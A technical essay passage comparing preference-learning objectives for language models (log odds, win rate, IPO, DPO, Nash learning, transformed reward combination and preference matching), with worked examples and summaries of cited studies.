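Under log odds, raising a win rate from 90% to 99% counts more than six times as much as raising it from 50% to 59%. This weighting is hard to justify by the number of people who would be more satisfied. It makes sense if log odds measure utility, but that again requires the assumptions behind Fechner's argument.

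To show that the objectives can favour different responses, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made up choice probabilities for four responses. Response 4 beats each of the others with probability 0.75. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.99 but beats responses 3 and 4 with probability only 0.25. In their experiment, IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1. They attribute this result to the 0.99 probability.

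This explanation seems incomplete. If every pair is equally common and a response ties with itself, response 4 has the higher average log odds, at 0.82 against 0.60 for response 1. An exact Bradley-Terry fit would also put response 4 first, because it wins most often. The reported difference may therefore come from sampling or training. Raising 0.99 to 0.999 would increase response 1's average log odds to 1.18, the highest of the four, but a Bradley-Terry fit would still put response 4 first. Standard training maximises the fitted scores, so it is only guaranteed to maximise expected log odds when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Otherwise, the two can rank responses differently.

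### The best policy under a penalty

With the usual penalty, as noted earlier, the best policy generates each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/τ). To see why, write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy generates response *y*, π₀(*y*) for its starting probability and *s*(*y*) for its score. The developer maximises

Σ π(*y*) *s*(*y*) − τ Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

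The proof that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give takes three steps.

1. Divide by τ and combine the two sums. This gives Σ π(*y*) log(π₀(*y*)e^(*s*(*y*)/τ) / π(*y*)).
2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(*y*)e^(*s*(*y*)/τ) over all responses, and define π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*)e^(*s*(*y*)/τ)/Z. These are probabilities, since they add up to 1. The expression in step 1 now equals log Z − Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π\*(*y*)).
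3. The developer's choice of policy doesn't affect log Z. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π\*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*.

The formula requires a cardinal score, because the gap between two responses' scores determines how much the policy changes their relative probabilities. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same result for a fitted Bradley-Terry reward. For other choices of Ψ, a response's score is its average value of Ψ against the comparison policy.

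Suppose the starting policy generates A and B equally often, and everyone chooses A over B. If the scores are log odds, their difference is infinite, so the best policy always generates A, however large the penalty weight τ is. If the scores are expected win probabilities, A wins 75% of the time against a random draw from the starting policy (half the draws are also A, and A wins half of those comparisons), and B wins 25%. The difference is then 0.5, so the penalty still has an effect, and the best policy generates A with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.99 when τ is 0.1.

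Unanimous records are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time, and a single comparison is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF often avoids the problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. In a simulation with three responses and one comparison per pair, DPO put nearly all its probability on the response that had won twice, at every penalty weight they tried. IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was large.

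For each comparison, IPO adjusts the policy so that

log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − log(π₀(winner)/π₀(loser))

is close to 1/(2τ). If 80% of comparisons favour A and 20% favour B, the targets average 0.3/τ in A's favour, a finite amount that reflects the vote share. A small improvement and a large one that both win 80% of the time therefore get the same target. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) arranges these methods by the loss they apply to this difference, which is logistic in DPO and squared in IPO. That arrangement uses Ψ for the loss itself, so it should not be confused with the function of choice probability above.

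### The case for win rate

Evaluating a policy by its win rate avoids the assumption that choices reveal utility. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that the comparisons themselves support. They impose two conditions:

- If there is one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the evaluation must be an increasing function *h* of the probability that people choose the response.
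- If a policy generates a mixture of responses, its evaluation must be the average of their evaluations, weighted by how often it generates each one. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Any policy, set of prompts and opponent can be broken down into single cases, so the evaluation must be the average of *h*(P) over the prompts and responses that occur. The second condition rules out evaluating the policy by accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, because the policy might rarely generate the responses in those pairs.

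The theorem supports ordinary win rate less strongly than it first appears to, because it leaves *h* open. The result is the ordinary win rate if *h* is the probability itself, but it is the average score minus a constant if *h* is the log odds and Bradley-Terry is correct. Both satisfy the two conditions, yet they rank X and Y in opposite orders. A developer therefore still has to decide how much an increase in probability from 0.90 to 0.99 is worth. The theorem also excludes grades, payments and response times, since it covers only choice probabilities.

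Zhang and Ranganath prove that the choice of *h* makes no difference if Bradley-Terry is correct and there is no penalty. Every increasing *h* then favours a policy that always generates the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and that policy has the highest possible win rate against any opponent. This is another case in which the order of the scores is enough. The result assumes that training can reach the best policy, so it doesn't help a developer who must choose between X and Y.

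They also tested whether the objective matters in practice by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on two datasets to maximise expected log odds, probability or log probability. They tried four penalty weights and three ways of estimating the choice probabilities. A separate model supplied the preferences and measured the win rate against the starting policy.

No objective was consistently best, although the researchers judged all of them by ordinary win rate, which should favour the one that maximises it directly. Some runs ended up worse than the starting policy. On Anthropic's data, training on log odds with the weakest penalty gave a win rate of 70% with fitted Bradley-Terry scores, but only 42% with the judge's own probabilities, which contained no estimation error. How far a run reduced its training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of objective did. For models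 trained like these, optimisation difficulties may hide the differences between objectives.

The loss is also an unreliable guide to when to stop training. Zhang and Ranganath show that a policy's win rate can fall even as its DPO loss improves. For example, the policy might learn to order the pairs in the dataset correctly while generating more bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain. They recommend measuring win rate directly to choose between saved versions of a policy.

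### Nash learning from human feedback

A win rate against a fixed opponent may reward a policy for exploiting that opponent's weaknesses. In Nash learning from human feedback, the opponent is instead a policy that is also optimized to win. Without any penalty, the equilibrium of this game is the unbeaten policy mentioned earlier.

If a single response beats every other, the best strategy is to always generate it. Response 4 does this in the example with four responses. If we remove it, the others form a cycle. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.99, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.75, and response 3 beats response 1 with probability 0.75. The equilibrium policy generates response 3 about half the time and each of the others about a quarter of the time. This policy wins exactly half its comparisons against any of the three responses.

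These proportions depend on the probabilities as well as on which response wins each pair. If the figure of 0.99 were 0.75, the policy would generate each response a third of the time. Nash learning therefore needs accurate choice probabilities, even though it doesn't use scores. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict, because most people would still prefer some other response to whichever one a user receives.

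According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a version of IPO that gathers new responses during training is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning. Zhang and Ranganath see no reason to limit the game between policies in Nash learning to ordinary win probability. If each policy instead maximised its expected log probability of winning, one policy's gain would no longer equal the other's loss, and the equilibrium could differ.

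### Combining several rewards

Developers often want responses to be good in several ways, such as helpful and harmless, and train a separate reward model for each. They usually add the scores, perhaps with weights. This requires cardinal scores even when the developer only wants the best of several responses, because the order of the totals depends on the sizes of the score differences. These differences must also be in comparable units across the models. Otherwise, the quality with the more consistent annotators would count for more in an unweighted sum.

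Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a different goal. They call a response good if an annotator would choose it over a reference response to the same prompt, and they aim to generate good responses more often. By the formula for the best policy, a reward *u* multiplies a response's starting probability by e^(*u*/τ). To multiply it by the probability of being good instead, with τ equal to 1, the reward must be the logarithm of that probability:

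*u* = log σ(score of the response − score of the reference)

Subtracting the reference's score is necessary because it removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The transformation is nonlinear, so that constant would otherwise change the relative rewards.

The transformation greatly reduces the reward for improving responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. If τ is 1 and the two responses start out equally likely, training on ordinary scores makes the better response about ten times as likely as the other. Training on the transformed scores makes it only 1.01 times as likely. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would notice much difference between two such responses, or that the reward model could reliably tell them apart.

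If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for any given response, adding the two transformed scores gives the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both respects. The next table uses the probabilities from their example.

| Response | More helpful than reference | More harmless than reference | Sum of log odds | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
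| Unbalanced | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

Adding the untransformed scores gives the two responses the same total, because one response's extreme harmlessness makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. Adding the transformed scores favours the balanced response. This second method requires accurate choice probabilities and a sensible reference, but it doesn't require a score difference to measure how much better one response is.

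Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness alone, the reference score was that of a polite refusal to answer. For helpfulness alone, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for each prompt. Policies trained on transformed scores won more often than policies trained on ordinary scores at every distance from the starting policy. Their answers also showed fewer of the features that the reward models scored too highly, such as list formatting or telling the user to consult a professional. In the helpfulness test, subtracting the reference score without applying the curve made no difference, and applying the curve without subtracting the reference score made the results worse.

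The transformed sum of the two rewards also did better, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of up to 191 responses. With one reward model, the transformation preserves the order of responses to each prompt, so it can't change which one scores highest. The gain in best-of-N sampling must therefore come from how the two rewards combine. But a response counted as a success if it beat the starting policy's median on both qualities, which is close to what the transformed sum is designed to maximise. The judges were also language models, so the results don't measure how often people would prefer the responses.

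### Reproducing choice probabilities

So far the aim has been to generate better responses more often. A developer might instead want a policy's responses to reflect how opinion is divided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain would want to know whether customers split 90% to 10% or 20% to 80%, and a model that always names the more popular dish wouldn't show those proportions.

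A policy that maximises expected score without a penalty generates only the highest-scoring response, even if people prefer it by 51% to 49%. With a penalty, the best policy can reproduce the choice probability. Suppose A scores 1 more than B and the starting policy generates them equally often. The best policy then generates A with probability σ(1/τ), where τ is the penalty's weight. When τ is 1, this is 0.73, the same as the choice probability. When τ is 0.1, it is over 0.9999.

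The starting policy can also distort the result. If it generates A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, the best policy with τ equal to 1 generates A only 40% of the time, although 73% of people choose A. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it would remain even with a perfect reward model. In extreme cases, training almost eliminates responses that a minority prefers, which they call preference collapse.

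Their alternative, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety:

average of (*s*(*y*) − log π(*y*))

If we remove π₀ and set τ to 1, the best policy generates each response with probability proportional to e^(*s*(*y*)), which is its Plackett-Luce probability of being chosen from all possible responses. This is the same as using the standard penalty with a weight of 1 and a uniform starting policy. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on a response's own probability gives this result, apart from terms that don't affect the best policy.

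The method works poorly on real text because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible answers can still give them some probability. When Xiao and colleagues applied preference matching directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and it is usually low for fluent text. They therefore limited the matching to responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalised all others.

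With this change, the divergence between the policy and the reward model's probabilities was 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16 for standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, it was 1.57 compared with 2.23. The policies came closer to the reward model's probabilities, but this is evidence that they came closer to the distribution of people's opinions only if the reward model predicts vote shares accurately.

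Even accurate vote shares for pairs of responses may not give the right shares of opinions. Suppose 73% of people prefer an answer recommending the vegan dish to one recommending the meat dish. If the meat recommendation can be worded in three equally good ways and the vegan one in only one, preference matching generates the vegan recommendation only 48% of the time. Luce's choice axiom has the same problem with nearly identical poems. A developer who wants to reproduce the shares of opinions would have to group responses by the opinion they express.

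Training a policy to reproduce a choice probability makes sense only if the probability describes differences in taste that the developer wants to preserve. Careless annotators might choose a correct medical answer over an incorrect one only 73% of the time, or a reward model might predict 0.73 because it has seen too few similar answers. In either case, a policy that matches the probability would give the incorrect answer 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.
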